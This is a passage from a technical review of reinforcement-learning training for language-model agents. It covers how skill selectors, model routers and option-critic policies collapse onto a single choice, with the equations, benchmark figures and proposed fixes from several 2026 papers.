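Here *n* is the number of times that the attempts in the group opened a file.

The table applies this to an invented group of eight attempts, four of which succeed. The eight attempts open ten files in all, and two of those openings have *u* = 1, so the average to subtract is 0.2.

| Files opened | Attempts | Result | Outcome advantage | Selector advantage of each opening |
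|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 1 | Success | +1 | +0.8 |
| Only the correct one | 1 | Failure | −1 | +0.8 |
| One misleading file | 1 | Success | +1 | −0.2 |
| One misleading file | 3 | Failure | −1 | −0.2 |
| The correct one and three others | 1 | Success | +1 | −0.2 |
| None | 1 | Success | +1 | – |

With outcome reward alone, the updates from the two attempts that opened only the correct file would cancel out. The attempt that opened four files would raise the probability of all four names, including the three wrong ones. SkillGate raises the probability of the correct name in both of the first two rows and lowers the probability of the names in the rows with misleading or extra files.

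Opening every file would guarantee that the correct one is among them, but *u* is 0 for every file in an attempt that opens more than one. In the example, an agent that opened all 16 files instead of four would raise the number of openings to 22 and lower the average *u* to about 0.09. Each of its 16 openings would then have an advantage of about −0.09, for a total of −1.45, compared with −0.8 for opening four. The rule needs some attempts in the group to choose correctly. If all eight opened every file, every *u* and every advantage would be 0, and the selector would learn nothing from that prompt.

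SkillGate also sets the combined weight of the names to 0.2 times that of all the other trained tokens, so the names get a sixth of the total token weight however long the attempts are.

| Training | Task success | Opened the correct file | Opened a misleading file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.8% | 37.9% | 61.8% |
| Outcome reward, no files in training | 46.0% | 35.4% | 55.0% |
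| Outcome reward alone | 47.0% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward, file calls left out of the loss | 46.0% | 48.9% | 73.6% |
| Separate credit (SkillGate) | 53.2% | 83.9% | 21.8% |

Outcome reward did only one point better with the files available than without them, so nearly all of its gain probably came from doing the work better. It taught the model to open more files, both right and wrong ones. Leaving the calls that open files out of the loss did not help either, so it is not enough to avoid penalizing the choice for failures it did not cause.

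The comparison between 47.0 and 53.2 percent is not entirely fair, because SkillGate uses information about which file is correct and outcome reward doesn't. A better control uses the same information but spreads a bonus for choosing correctly over the whole attempt. On a smaller set of 280 trials, the success rate was 41.8 percent for that control, 42.1 percent for outcome reward alone, and 50.0 percent for SkillGate. The information helped little unless the credit went specifically to the tokens that make the choice.

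All these figures come from single training runs. On the 280 trials, SkillGate led outcome reward alone by 7.9 points (95 percent interval 2.1 to 14.3), but the interval accounts only for the selection of test tasks, not for variation between runs. On 147 tasks from a benchmark left out of training, the lead was 3.4 points, or five tasks. A simpler version that credited the first opening of the correct file and ignored any extra files scored 65.3 percent on those tasks, against SkillGate's 61.2, so the rule against extra files may not always help.

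A larger restriction is that every training task needs a known correct skill. A public library doesn't specify which skill is correct for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable file. Even the files marked as correct for those 147 test tasks contained recurring errors, such as wrong service addresses and mishandled dates, which the team had to find and repair. The method also can't reward an agent for opening no file, because such an attempt has no file name to credit. After training, the agent opened a file in 98.2 percent of trials.

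### Estimating credit without a known answer

Other methods try to assign credit more accurately from the task results. *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026) multiplies the ordinary advantage by a larger factor at tokens that seem important. This could give more weight to a skill's name, but it never changes the sign of the advantage. If the agent chooses the right skill but then fails the task, the method may penalise the correct choice even more heavily.

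*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a method that can soften or reverse such a penalty. For each prompt, it compares the average reward of attempts that called a tool with that of attempts that answered directly. It then raises the advantage of the opening tokens in the kind with the higher average and lowers the advantage of those in the other kind by the same amount. The method doesn't need a known answer, but it does need attempts of both kinds at the same prompt. With 16 files and eight attempts that each open one file, at least half the files would never be opened, and most of the rest would be opened only once.

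Pooling results across tasks gets around this shortage. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that builds its own library of written strategies, mainly on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. For each task, the model writes a search query, ranks the strategies that the search returns, follows the top one, and afterwards writes a new strategy. The new strategy enters the library if the attempt succeeded. Every strategy *s* has a running score U(s), updated after each attempt with result *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

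$$U(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha\, r$$

The model gets a separate reward for ranking strategies in the order of these scores, and another for doing better than the scores of the retrieved strategies would predict. The full system completed 97.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 94.0 percent without the ranking reward and 90.2 percent with neither of these rewards.

Without the two rewards, the system also came to rely on a few similar strategies from the library. With both, it frequently used nearly twice as many strategies, and they covered a wider range of approaches. This looks like a mild form of selection collapse in a system whose basic reward is given only for finished tasks. But Shi and colleagues removed both rewards at once for this comparison, so the narrowing may partly reflect which strategies entered the library, or early commitment to whatever worked first.

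The running score is also a rough measure of usefulness. It changes for every strategy the search returned, whether or not the agent followed it. Two strategies that always appear together get identical updates, so only tasks where one appears without the other can show which one helps. A useless strategy that the search returns mostly on easy tasks will earn a high score, much as a status check does under a success-rate reward.

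### When the best choice is no skill

Whether a skill helped depends on what would have happened without it. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without access to a skill library, for 513 pairs of runs. Access turned a failure into a success in 13.5 percent of the pairs and a success into a failure in 8.4 percent. In the other 78.2 percent it made no clear difference. For one of the models, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, access hurt more often than it helped, with 16 tasks lost and five gained out of 124.

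These figures measure the effect of access to the whole library, not the benefit of any single skill. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since adding a list of skills to the prompt can turn a borderline run into a success or a failure. Still, the figures suggest that a reward for using skills would mostly go to calls that change nothing.

A skill's relevance to the task poorly predicts whether calling it will help. Helpful calls averaged 0.721 on a standard measure of similarity between the task and the skill's description, and harmful calls averaged 0.719. In one harmful call, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit price of $150. The agent called a skill for placing stock orders, looked up the current price of $227.16, and used that price instead of the user's limit. The order failed for lack of money. Without the skill, the agent placed the order correctly.

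Chen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent when not to call a skill. They trained a model on ALFWorld with GRPO, with and without skills, and found no stable pattern. The number of skill calls per episode went from 11.1 before training to 1.3 at step 5, 12.3 at step 15 and 2.5 at step 40. The version with skills was ahead by 21.8 points at step 25 but behind by 20.4 at step 40. By then it succeeded in every episode without a skill call and in only 22.2 percent of the others. That gap doesn't prove that the calls caused the failures, because the agent may call skills mainly when it is already in trouble.

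However, this experiment did not test outcome reward alone. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task, but the version with skills also received 1 each time a skill ran without an error. As described, ten such calls would earn as much reward as finishing the task. The bonus may explain some of the instability, although the agent did not settle on calling skills as often as possible.

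To create the missing comparison during training, they copy an unfinished attempt, force the agent to call a skill in one copy and skip it in the other, and let both run to the end. If only one copy succeeds, it is the better example. If both succeed, the shorter one is better, and if both fail, they discard the pair. The model then trains on these pairs along with ordinary pairs of successful and failed attempts.

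An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned ALFWorld without skills succeeded on 78.9 percent of tasks. Giving it the skills lowered this to 75.8 percent, and three rounds of the new training raised it to 86.7 percent. Skill calls per episode fell from 2.55 to 0.44. On a function-calling benchmark, another model's success rate rose from 18.5 to 24.2 percent while its skill calls became slightly more frequent, so the training doesn't simply suppress skill use. In a one-round comparison on ALFWorld, training on pairs of whole attempts alone gave 75.0 percent success, and adding the forced comparisons gave 82.8 percent. The method doesn't require knowing the correct skill, but it requires an environment that can resume from the middle of an attempt, which many real tasks don't allow.

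### Model routers that always pick the same model

A selector can also collapse when there is no reward to exploit and no later work to obscure whether its choice was good. Model routers are an example. They choose which of several language models should answer a query, so that easy queries go to cheap models. Many are ordinary classifiers trained on examples labelled with the right choice.

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, built three routers for four Gemma 4 models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. They labelled each of 12,000 training queries from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with the cheapest model whose answer got full marks from a judge. The judge was the 26-billion-parameter model, one of the four being routed, which the paper lists as a limitation. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3 percent of the test queries,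 so a router that always chose it would score 79.3 percent. The three routers almost never chose another model, and they scored 79.27, 79.30 and 79.40 percent.

With labels this uneven, a router needs strong evidence to choose anything other than the most common label. The next most common label applied to 10 percent of queries, so the evidence in a query's text has to favour it by about eight to one before it becomes the more probable answer. The label for the largest model applied to only 4.2 percent, so it needs evidence of about 19 to one.

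Routers trained on random numbers instead of real features, or on shuffled labels, scored the same 79.3 percent, and Garg and Sagtani conclude that the imbalance alone caused the collapse. But the result also shows that the real features were no more useful than random ones. When they gave the rare labels more weight, the router used all four models, but its accuracy fell to 41.6 percent. On average, it recognised 31 percent of each model's queries, where guessing would give 25. Weak features probably contributed to the collapse too, because a router with good evidence about each query could overcome the imbalance.

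The paper reports accuracy losses of 7.9 points on Alpaca, 28 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 44 on the medical test MedQA. These figures appear to come from comparing how often the router picked the labelled model with how often a model answered correctly, which are different measures. The paper's results for the smallest model allow a more direct estimate.

| Queries | Smallest model's accuracy | Ceiling | Loss | Loss given in the paper |
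|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.4% | 86.6% | 20.2 points | 7.9 points |
| MMLU | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points | 28 points |
| MedQA | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points | 44 points |

The Alpaca ceiling assumes a perfect router. The other two ceilings are the accuracy of using the largest model for every query, which makes the wait about six times as long. The paper's headline loss of 13 to 17 points matches none of these rows. It seems to reflect how much grading errors and cut-off answers distort the estimated benefit of routing.

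Lai and Ye offer a competing explanation that doesn't depend on unbalanced labels, according to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026). Many routers predict a score for each model and pick the highest, and on many queries the top candidates are nearly tied. A small prediction error then decides the choice, and it tends to favour the model that is strongest overall. Suppose one model is right 85 percent of the time on average and a cheaper one 80 percent, but on a certain kind of query the cheaper one leads by 84 to 82. A router that has learned little beyond the averages will always send those queries to the stronger model.

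The two explanations predict collapse to different models. Routers trained on labels for the cheapest adequate model should collapse to the most common label, which was the smallest model in Garg and Sagtani's data. Routers that predict scores should collapse to the strongest model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the second pattern in *The Routing Plateau*, which compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with accuracy as the goal. The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general. Even the best ones were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect router, and the top five methods, which included Lai and Ye's own router, differed by only 0.22 points on average.

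Most of the loss, though, came from queries where the choice of model mattered a great deal, so near ties can't fully explain it. On a benchmark with nine models, queries that at most three could answer made up 14 percent of the total but about 65 percent of the gap to a perfect router. The routers still sent these queries to the models strongest overall. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

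The query may not contain enough information to choose between models. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), a router designed to avoid several common faults did no better than random choice between two well-matched models, within the margin of error. If nothing in the query separates the candidates, the most accurate policy is to always pick the one with the best average, and training the selector better won't improve on it. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router the beginning of each model's answer before it chooses.

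## How a policy settles on one choice

If a router can't tell queries apart, sending them all to one model is a good policy. But policy-gradient training can also settle on one skill when the situation calls for another, because the skills the selector already picks most often have the most influence on the updates. A skill that is favored early tends to be picked more and more often. If it is the wrong one, the policy takes a long time to correct, and it may stop picking other skills that are just as good.

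### The dynamics with two skills

A selector usually computes a score for each skill, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If the logits are θ₁ and θ₂, the probability of the first skill is

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2}}$$

The probability p depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a gap of about 4.6 gives p = 0.99.

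Suppose the skills earn average rewards r₁ and r₂, so that the selector earns J = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂. With a softmax, the slope of J along each logit is the skill's probability times its advantage:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_1} = p\,(r_1 - J) = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_2} = (1-p)(r_2 - J) = -\,p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

Training moves each logit along its slope, so the gap changes at the rate

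$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1 - \theta_2) = 2p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

With exact gradients, the probability p of choosing the better of two skills therefore always rises until it is close to 1. The size of the reward difference affects only the speed. A difference of 0.001 leads to the same nearly deterministic policy as a difference of 1, but takes a thousand times as long.

The speed also depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A selector that gives the wrong skill a probability of 0.99 therefore starts to close the gap about 25 times more slowly than it would from an even split. The probability itself recovers even more slowly, by a factor of about 640, because the softmax is nearly flat at both ends.

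In the earlier example, writing the result was worth 0.8 and searching was worth 0.6. Some unlucky first attempts had pushed the selector towards searching. The table shows how many updates the selector would then need with exact gradients and a step size of 1.

| Initial probability of writing | Updates to reach 50% | Updates to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 33 |
| 10% | 33 | 66 |
| 1% | 270 | 304 |
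| 0.1% | 2,532 | 2,565 |

Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples. If the policy chooses writing with a probability of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no writing, so they provide no comparison between the two skills. GRPO's normalisation compensates a little by enlarging the advantage of a rare better attempt. If each skill's reward is fixed, the normalisation reduces the slowdown at 1 percent from a factor of 25 to about 18.

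### Gravity wells

In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) start from the formula for the slope. They use the term "softmax gravity well" for the neighbourhood of a policy that always picks the same inferior action. Training can be drawn into such a well, where progress slows.

They ran 20 trials with six actions, random rewards and random starting policies, using exact gradients throughout. Some trials quickly found the best action. Others stayed near an inferior one and took many orders of magnitude longer, although softmax policy gradient provably reaches the best action in the end. The paper also proves a lower bound. For any step size up to 1, there are starting policies from which the time to escape is at least

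$$t_0 = \frac{C}{\Delta \cdot \pi_1(a^*)}$$

where Δ is the reward difference between the best and second-best actions, π₁(a*) is the initial probability of the best action, and C is a positive constant. The table above follows the same pattern, with a tenfold lower starting probability making the recovery almost ten times longer. Larger steps and normalised gradients did not work well even on simple problems.

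When a policy chooses between two skills, the better one steadily gains probability, though slowly, but with three the best can fall further behind an inferior one that the policy already favours. Mei and Osband (2026) explain how this happens in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The worst actions pull the average reward below the reward of the favoured action, which gives that action a positive advantage. Because the policy picks it almost every time, its logit can rise faster than that of the best action, which has a larger advantage but hardly any probability.

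In one example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second action's logit initially rises more than four times as fast as the first's, so the policy shifts from the worst action toward the second best. It needs over 7,000 iterations to escape the second-best action.

The same condition applies to the status check, the search and the writing step, if training uses their true values of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Once the selector almost always searches, writing gains on searching only if it is at least 1.5 times as likely as the status check. Below that ratio, searching extends its lead over writing because of the status check. So removing a useless skill from the list can help even if the selector hardly ever picks it.

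Both papers propose a different update. Mei and colleagues replace the softmax with the escort transform, which weakens the effect of the probability π on the slope. In one version √π replaces π, so an action with a probability of 0.01 gets a factor of 0.1. Mei and Osband keep the softmax but weight each action's term by a function of its advantage times its surprisal, −log π. This weight shrinks the terms of rare actions with negative advantages, which removes most of their contribution to the inferior action that the policy currently favours.

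In the limit where the method drops all negative advantages, the escape time has a proven bound that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the favourite's probability and the best action's, but also in inverse proportion to the total probability of all actions other than the favourite. With only two skills, there are no harmful third actions to remove, so the method doesn't speed up recovery. When the better skill has a probability of 1 percent, the gap closes at 0.0196 times the reward difference, compared with 0.0198 for the ordinary update.

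The proofs cover policies that store separate parameters for each state, and the paper gives a counterexample for policies that share parameters between states, as neural networks do. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network still recovered from bad starting points faster with the new update.

### When two answers are equally good

If r₁ = r₂, the gap in the two-skill formula doesn't change. Every value of p earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't favor either skill. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state that without an entropy term, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof supports a weaker claim, that any mixture of correct responses reaches the maximum. Policies that always give the same correct response are only the corners of that set of solutions.

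Training can still lead the selector to choose one skill almost every time, partly through chance. Suppose both skills succeed 60 percent of the time. In a group with four attempts at each, one skill may succeed three times and the other twice, and the update then favours the first. These updates cancel out on average, but nothing brings the selector back after several in a row favour the same skill. The updates also become smaller as one skill becomes rare, so once the selector rarely chooses a skill, it stays that way for a long time.

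In the simplest version of this random walk, the policy makes one attempt per update and always receives a reward of 1, with no baseline subtracted. With a step size of 0.1, one of two identical skills reaches 99 percent probability after about 5,900 updates on average. GRPO would not change the policy at all in this case, because it drifts only when rewards vary by chance.

A second effect occurs even with exact gradients, as long as the policy still fails some of the time. Suppose answers A and B both earn 1 and a failure earns 0. If the policy fails with probability F, its average reward is 1 − F, and both correct answers have the same advantage, F. Their updates still differ, because the softmax multiplies the advantage by the answer's probability:

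$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = F\,(p_A - p_B)$$

Whichever correct answer is already more common pulls ahead. The table follows an invented policy that starts with A twice as likely as B.

| Failures | Answer A | Answer B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 43 |

The ratio grows without limit, but more and more slowly, because the advantage F shrinks toward zero as failures become rarer. Each tenfold reduction in failures takes roughly ten times as long as the previous one. A real run would therefore lose most of its variety while the model is still learning to succeed, when the rising success rate makes training look healthy.

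Ma, Wen and colleagues also found that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematical problems raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence. This is consistent with a policy becoming deterministic, but it doesn't show how many correct answers the model stopped producing, because confidence would also rise if training had removed only wrong ones.

### Is the objective to blame?

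Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the objective. They reduce the problem to a policy that picks a final outcome directly and receives a reward for it, with no intermediate steps, exploration problems or noise. From the slope of the expected reward they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

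where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. An outcome with a slightly larger product p·a gains on the others. The gain raises its probability, which increases the product again, and the paper concludes that the process can end only with all the probability on one outcome. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties oppose this pressure, in the paper's account, but leave its source in place.

The equation is correct, and the table above shows that the feedback can separate two equally good answers. But the paper's conclusion that collapse does not depend on unequal rewards is too broad. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the equation predicts no change. The leading outcome's advantage also shrinks as its probability grows, because the average reward approaches that outcome's reward. This contradicts the paper's description of a gap that widens at an increasing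 rate.

Changing only the update can show whether the objective or the update causes the collapse. Mirror descent with a KL term, which Mei and colleagues discuss, maximises the same expected reward but multiplies each probability by e^{ηr}, where η is the step size, and then rescales the total to 1. Two answers with equal rewards get the same factor, so A would stay twice as likely as B while the failures disappeared. So when answers are equally good, maximising expected reward allows collapse but doesn't cause it. When the rewards differ, the objective itself favours a single outcome, because any mixture that includes a worse outcome has a lower expected reward.

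### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the factor p by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. The logits then follow

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

and come to rest when each outcome's probability equals its share of the total reward. If A and B both earn 1 and failures earn 0, the policy ends with half its choices on A and half on B. A common outcome now loses probability until the balance is restored.

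The result depends on the rewards being non-negative, and the method is not designed to maximise reward. With the true values of 0, 0.6 and 0.8 from the example, the selector would search 43 percent of the time and write 57 percent, for an average value of 0.71, while a selector that always writes would get 0.8. The method also does not correct a bad proxy. With the success rates of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40 as rewards, the status check would still be the most common choice at 49 percent, and the average true value would be 0.35. This is higher than the 0 from a fully collapsed selector but lower than the 0.47 from picking at random.

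With GRPO, the method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group, and sets a minimum on the estimate to avoid extreme rewards. Suppose five of eight attempts give answer A, one gives B and two fail. The scaled reward is 8/5 = 1.6 for each A and 8 for the B. After normalisation, the advantage is +2.54 for B, −0.17 for A and −0.85 for a failure. Answer A is correct, but it loses probability because it is common. If all eight attempts give A, all the advantages are zero, so the method can't bring back an answer that no longer appears in the samples.

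The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have many valid answers. The tasks were to propose causal graphs, three-dimensional block structures or logical formulas that fit some observations. Each valid answer earned a reward of 1. The table shows the share of all valid answers that Gemma-3 4B found, averaged over five training runs. FlowRL, an existing method, also tries to match the distribution of outcomes to their rewards.

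| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on tasks that suit the method because software can list the valid answers and recognise when two are the same. The gains also depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, the method found only 17.6 percent with groups of four attempts, barely more than ordinary GRPO, and between 26 and 35 percent with groups of 32, depending on the minimum probability. The 43.9 percent in the table is the best result from the 15 combinations the paper tried.

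A policy can settle on one of two equally rewarded choices because there are more ways to reach it. In a smaller experiment, a grid had two goals with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. Ordinary GRPO found both goals early in training, then collapsed onto the one with more paths despite an entropy term. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept visiting both goals at similar rates, though it still settled on a few paths to each. A skill can have the same advantage if, for example, many phrasings lead the model to call one tool and only a few lead it to call another.

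### Losing whole strategies

A language model almost never writes the same long solution twice, so counting identical outputs says little about its variety. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study solution strategies instead. They look at training with verifiable rewards, in which software checks each final answer, and define a strategy by how solutions affect one another during training. If U_i is the gradient of the log-probability of solution i, an update on solution j with advantage A_j changes the log-probability of solution i by about

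$$\eta\, A_j\, (U_i \cdot U_j)$$

where η is the learning rate. A positive product means that reinforcing one solution also reinforces the other. Solutions belong to the same strategy if they reinforce one another and respond in nearly the same way to updates on the rest. On a set of 500 mathematical problems, this grouping largely matched what another language model judged to be distinct solution methods.

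The paper's first theorem states that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability concentrate almost all the probability for a question on one strategy. It assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 and that several quantities differ greatly in scale:

$$\eta \ll \epsilon_{\text{clip}} < 1 \ll |\tau| \ll \frac{1}{\eta} \ll |\tau|^3$$

Here |τ| is the length of a solution and ε_clip limits how far one update can change the policy. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, solutions must be much longer than 100 tokens and much shorter than a million. Long mathematical reasoning falls in this range, but the output of a selector that writes only a short tool call does not.

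The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy, and this minimum grows with the accuracy and the number of questions. The two theorems are meant to explain why accuracy often rises for a long time and then drops abruptly. The proposed explanation is that training removes strategies until too few remain. The link between the two theorems is the weakest part of the argument, because a model with one reliable strategy for each question would have lost its variety on every question without losing any accuracy. The minimum also contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to predict when accuracy will drop.

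The theory has an exception for tests with few possible answers, where strategies can concentrate without a collapse in accuracy. Experimental results on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, are consistent with this.

According to a third theorem, a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength can't always prevent the concentration. The optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference policy by reward. With either penalty, if the best strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to the penalty's strength, the optimal policy still puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. The theorem doesn't rule out that a stronger penalty could prevent this, and it doesn't apply to strategies that earn the same reward. In experiments on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, GRPO collapsed with either penalty, as did all three methods without one.

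### Balancing strategies during training

In Mesh Learning, which Huang and colleagues propose, a stronger language model writes four short descriptions of different methods for each question before training. The descriptions contain no calculations or answers. The model being trained then makes a separate set of attempts with each description. This ensures that every method appears in the samples, which inverse probability scaling can't guarantee.

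The second part is a penalty on unequal growth. For each method i, let z_i be the average log-probability of its correct solutions and z_i^ref the same average under the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{uniform} \,\|\, \operatorname{softmax}(z - z^{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The penalty is zero when all methods have grown by the same amount, so unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it doesn't oppose general improvement. If one method grows faster than the others, the penalty slows it down and pushes up the ones that lag. It uses only correct solutions, so it doesn't reward variety among wrong ones.

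| Qwen3-4B, accuracy averaged over four attempts | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3% | 21.6% | 62.5% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with method descriptions only | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% |

The figures for GRPO presumably come from before its collapse, since they are far above the untrained model's. Adding the descriptions without the penalty made no difference to GRPO, so the descriptions alone don't explain the gain. But an AIME competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of 13.4 points amounts to four problems. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B over the best competing method were smaller, at 3.3 points on AIME 2026 and 1.6 on MATH-500.

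Results with many attempts are a better test of variety. With Qwen3-4B and 128 attempts at each problem, Mesh Learning's solve rate on AIME 2026 was 32.6 percentage points higher than that of the other methods. A model that has only become more accurate with the approach it uses most should gain little from so many attempts.

An agent with named skills already has a list of alternatives, so it might not need the descriptions. But equal growth is a reasonable aim only if every skill on the list is worth keeping. If the selector should learn to stop checking an empty deck, the penalty would need to exclude the status check or measure success by something other than the call's own report.

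### The Echo Trap in language-model agents

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning over several turns can collapse in a similar way. *RAGEN* (2025) calls this pattern the Echo Trap. The agent repeats reasoning that earned rewards before, the rewards of different attempts suddenly become more alike, and the gradients spike.

The first warning sign is that attempts in the same group earn similar rewards. Attempts that do the same thing tend to earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Attempts also earn the same reward when they all succeed, so similar rewards are worrying when the average reward is still low or has stopped rising.

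The spikes may partly come from normalisation and rare choices. If 15 of 16 attempts get the same reward and one does better, GRPO's normalisation gives that one an advantage of about +3.9. An unlikely choice also has a steep log-probability gradient, so one unusual success can cause a large update in a policy that otherwise hardly changes.

Entropy should also fall when the agent repeats one response, but it is a less reliable sign. Wang and colleagues found template collapse even when entropy was stable, and they attribute it to the same loss of reward variation. When all attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards, the task gradient weakens, and regularisation terms that do not depend on the input start to dominate.

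Huang and colleagues offer another early signal, computed from the gradients v_i of each attempt's log-probability with respect to the model's logits:

$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i v_i \right\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

The index is about 1 when the attempts are unrelated and equals the number of attempts when their gradients are identical. The paper sets the alarm threshold at 1.013, based on the index's normal variation before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell. That leaves time to act, but the alarm is a poor guide to how close the collapse is.

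*RAGEN* responds to the Echo Trap with a modified training method, StarPO-S. It filters the attempts it trains on to favour prompts with varied rewards, which keeps updates focused on attempts the agent can still learn from. It also adds a critic, a learned estimate of future reward that serves as the baseline, and stabilises the gradients, which both reduce the effect of noisy or extreme updates. All three changes leave the reward as it was, so they can help an agent that has committed too early, but not one that repeats a status check because doing so gets the highest reward.

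## Collapse among learned options

Most of the selectors described so far chose from skills prepared in advance. An agent can also learn its skills and its selector together, from the same reward. The best-known method is option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup presented in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). In its two classic degenerate results, either every option ends after a single step or one option does everything.

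### Learning everything from one return

With option-critic, the designer chooses only the number of options. Training adjusts the selector and each option's sub-policy and termination rule to increase the total task reward, without subgoals or extra rewards.

This can find sensible structure. Bacon and colleagues tested it in Four Rooms, a small grid maze of rooms connected by doorways. The options learned to end mostly near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as special. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two agents without options. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to move up and the other to move down.

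The ending rule learns from a comparison between carrying on and choosing again. Suppose the agent arrives in state s while option o is running. If β is the probability that the option ends there, the expected future reward is

$$u(s,o) = (1-\beta)\,q(s,o) + \beta\,v(s)$$

where q(s, o) is the value of continuing with the option and v(s) is the value of letting the selector choose afresh. The slope of u with respect to β is v(s) − q(s, o), which is the negative of the option's advantage, A(s, o) = q(s, o) − v(s). Training therefore raises β when the running option is worse than a fresh choice and lowers it when the option is better.

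### Why options shrink to one step

If the selector always picks the best option, a fresh choice is worth as much as the best option:

$$A(s,o) = q(s,o) - \max_{o'} q(s,o') \le 0$$

The advantage is never positive, so training can raise the probability of ending an option but never lower it. With two options worth 1.0 and 0.9, the weaker one has an advantage of −0.1 and becomes more likely to end. The better one has an advantage of 0, so its probability of ending doesn't change.

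With exact values, this would end only inferior options. But value estimates fluctuate during training, and Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that noise alone can make one option look worse than another. Each time this happens, the option's probability of ending rises, and it doesn't fall when the option looks best again, so over a long run it drifts towards 1.

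A selector that explores weakens this effect slightly. If it picks an option at random 10 percent of the time and v(s) is the average over its choices, then v(s) is 0.995 in the example. The better option then has an advantage of +0.005, but the weaker one still has −0.095.

The task reward doesn't discourage options from shrinking to single steps. Single actions are enough to behave optimally in any such task, so an agent that chooses again at every step need not lose any reward. Bacon and colleagues gave this explanation after seeing options shrink on Atari games. The agent does lose the benefits of having options, such as making fewer decisions or exploring in longer, coherent stretches. The selector may still use all the options equally often, so high entropy in its choices doesn't rule out the problem.

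The second degenerate result, one option doing everything, is a form of selection collapse. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), only the best current option gets updated in a given state, and eventually a single option dominates the whole task. The preferred option improves with practice while the others stay untrained, until it really is the best choice. This adds to the softmax's tendency to commit early. The reward need not fall here either, since a single sub-policy can represent the optimal behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues still list a general solution to both problems as an open question.

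### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by adding 0.01 to the advantage A in the ending rule. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this kind of term as a deliberation cost in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes computation, so the agent receives a penalty η whenever an option ends. The ending rule then uses A + η in place of A.

With η = 0.02 in the example above, the better option gets +0.02, so training now pushes it to last longer. The weaker option gets −0.08 and still becomes more likely to end. An option that trails the best by only 0.01 gets +0.01 and continues. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes η as the margin by which another option must be better to replace the current one.

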